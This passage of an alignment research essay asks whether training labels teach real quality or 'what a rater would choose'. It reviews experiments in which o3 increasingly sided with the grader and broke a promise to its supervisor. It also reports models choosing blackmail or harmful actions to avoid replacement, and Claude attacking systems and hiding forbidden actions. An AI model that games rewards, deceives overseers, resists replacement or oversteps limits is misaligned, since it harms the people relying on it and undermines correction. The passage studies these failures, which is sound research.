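If the rival concept, "what a rater would choose", predicts all the labels, its description has no exceptions to list. A learner that prefers the shortest description will therefore adopt real quality only if the instructions for reading it out of the model are more than 1,414 bits shorter than those for the rival. That difference is large compared with the prompt that brought out most of Olmo3-32B's ability in school mathematics, which probably took only a few hundred bits. If prompts of that length can identify both concepts, their instructions differ in length by at most a few hundred bits, and the learner will adopt the rival.

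More labels of the same quality would make this worse. At the same error rate, 100 comparisons give the rival an advantage of only 14 bits. If the rival's readout is 100 bits longer than that of real quality, the rival comes out ahead only after about 700 comparisons. *Alignment By Default* describes the same problem without numbers. Wentworth hoped that training data might be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal how people produced the data. He acknowledged that there might be no such level of quality.

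Correcting some of the mistakes helps more than one might expect, because each corrected label is also an exception to the rival.

| Mistakes corrected | Bits to list exceptions to real quality | Bits to list exceptions to the rival | Rival's advantage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,414 | 0 | 1,414 |
| 50 | 1,124 | 454 | about 670 |
| 100 | 808 | 808 | 0 |

Correcting a quarter of the mistakes cuts the rival's advantage by more than half, and correcting half of them removes it. But people must first recognise the mistakes, and they can't do that for tasks beyond their own judgement.

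The calculation also assumes that the rival predicts every mistake. No concept predicts random slips, so both descriptions would have to list those. If half of the 200 mistakes were random, the rival's advantage would fall to about 600 bits. Gradient descent doesn't search for the shortest description, either. The accuracy of Burns and colleagues' student models peaked early, which suggests that they first learned something close to the intended concept and only later the teacher's mistakes. The calculation therefore shows which concept the labels support more strongly, but doesn't predict which one a given model will learn.

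One could try to avoid the raters altogether by searching for a concept with the formal structure of a value. Hänni, writing for a team that wanted to extend contrast-consistent search to other concepts, considers this for preferences between gambles. If U measures how much an agent values an outcome, then a gamble that gives A with probability p and B otherwise should satisfy

U(gamble) = p·U(A) + (1 − p)·U(B)

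A researcher could look for a direction in the activations that fits this equation, but the average of any quantity also fits it, including the expected amount of money or the expected number of raters who approve. Hänni suggests first using prompts or fine-tuning to make the model's preferences more salient, but this again raises the question of which concept the prompts would make salient.

### What recent training experiments add

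The most direct evidence that a grader can become a successful rival comes from the o3 experiments mentioned earlier, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. To tell reward-seeking from intended behaviour, the researchers made the grader and the developers disagree:

1. They wrote synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the leadership wants ordinary for-loops.
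2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used list comprehensions. If the model follows the grader, the first copy should use them more.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such a statement as a test. The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains why the comparison needs two opposed authorities. If the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might write list comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or because the documents mentioned them so often.

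The versions of o3 came from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities. The growing tendency to side with the grader was measured as an average over 14 coding evaluations. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against developers, the gap changed much less.

The next experiment tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise its supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the work only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

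| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In its written reasoning, the late version sometimes acknowledged the conflict before it broke the promise, so it represented what its developers wanted but acted on something else. The design makes this unusually clear because the documents describe both authorities' preferences and swap them between copies. The gap grew so much over one training run that a difference in how accessible the two preferences are is unlikely to explain it.

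The study doesn't show that values are hard to elicit in general, because the versions of o3 had no safety training and the replication attempt with Olmo 3 found no such trend. The documents may also have done more than change beliefs about the grader. In the early version, both sets lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because they made the model think more about honesty. But the measure did identify the right authority for each copy on short Python tasks when the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, to please users, the grader or the leadership. A version of the same model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on its rewards sided with the grader by 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

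Other experiments have changed which value a model learns from the same labels. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model on different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to valuing affordability, and the other attributed them to attachment to America. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred affordable things in areas such as art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

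This is strong evidence that labels alone don't determine the value a model learns. It also shows that developers can influence the outcome by making the intended value salient beforehand. In a more realistic test, models acting as a company's email agent could take harmful actions to avoid being replaced. Training on documents explaining how a model should think about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on short conversations, reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced it nearly as much. Training on the documents also reduced the amount of fine-tuning data needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. However, the documents totalled 41 million tokens, so the developers needed less fine-tuning data only because they had already done this additional training to make the concept salient.

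*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's work on its own models, gives evidence on whether a model applies the elicited value in new situations. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples without the reasoning fit many concepts, including "ignore this kind of opportunity", and the reasoning presumably helps to exclude some of them.

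Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma reduced misbehaviour about as much as 85 million tokens of examples similar to the test, even though the conversations were much less like it. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on the similar examples hadn't reduced misbehaviour on held-out audits. The content of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

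Kutasov and colleagues think that much of the original misbehaviour came from pretraining. When its safety training doesn't clearly apply, the model may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in that story would. In support of this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about admirable AIs reduced the misbehaviour, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or similar temptations. So "what an AI does in fiction" appears to be another rival to the intended concept, and it seems to depend more on the situation than on the labels.

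After training on documents about the constitution, a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what it thinks itself. This gap between representing values and adopting them remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore describe the intended character accurately without adopting it as its own.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This counts against assuming that, because a pretrained model has a broad concept of good conduct, any reasonable set of good examples will select it. It is also consistent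 with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training generalises well but the most obvious kind doesn't.

Good results on an audit also don't show why the model behaved well. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may do well on alignment tests because it can predict what they reward. Kutasov and colleagues measured whether good behaviour carries over to new tests, but not whether it depends on the model's beliefs about the grader. Applying the method with two opposed authorities to models trained on advice and stories would help to find out. If the training elicited the intended value, the models should keep their promises even when they believe that the grader would reward breaking them.
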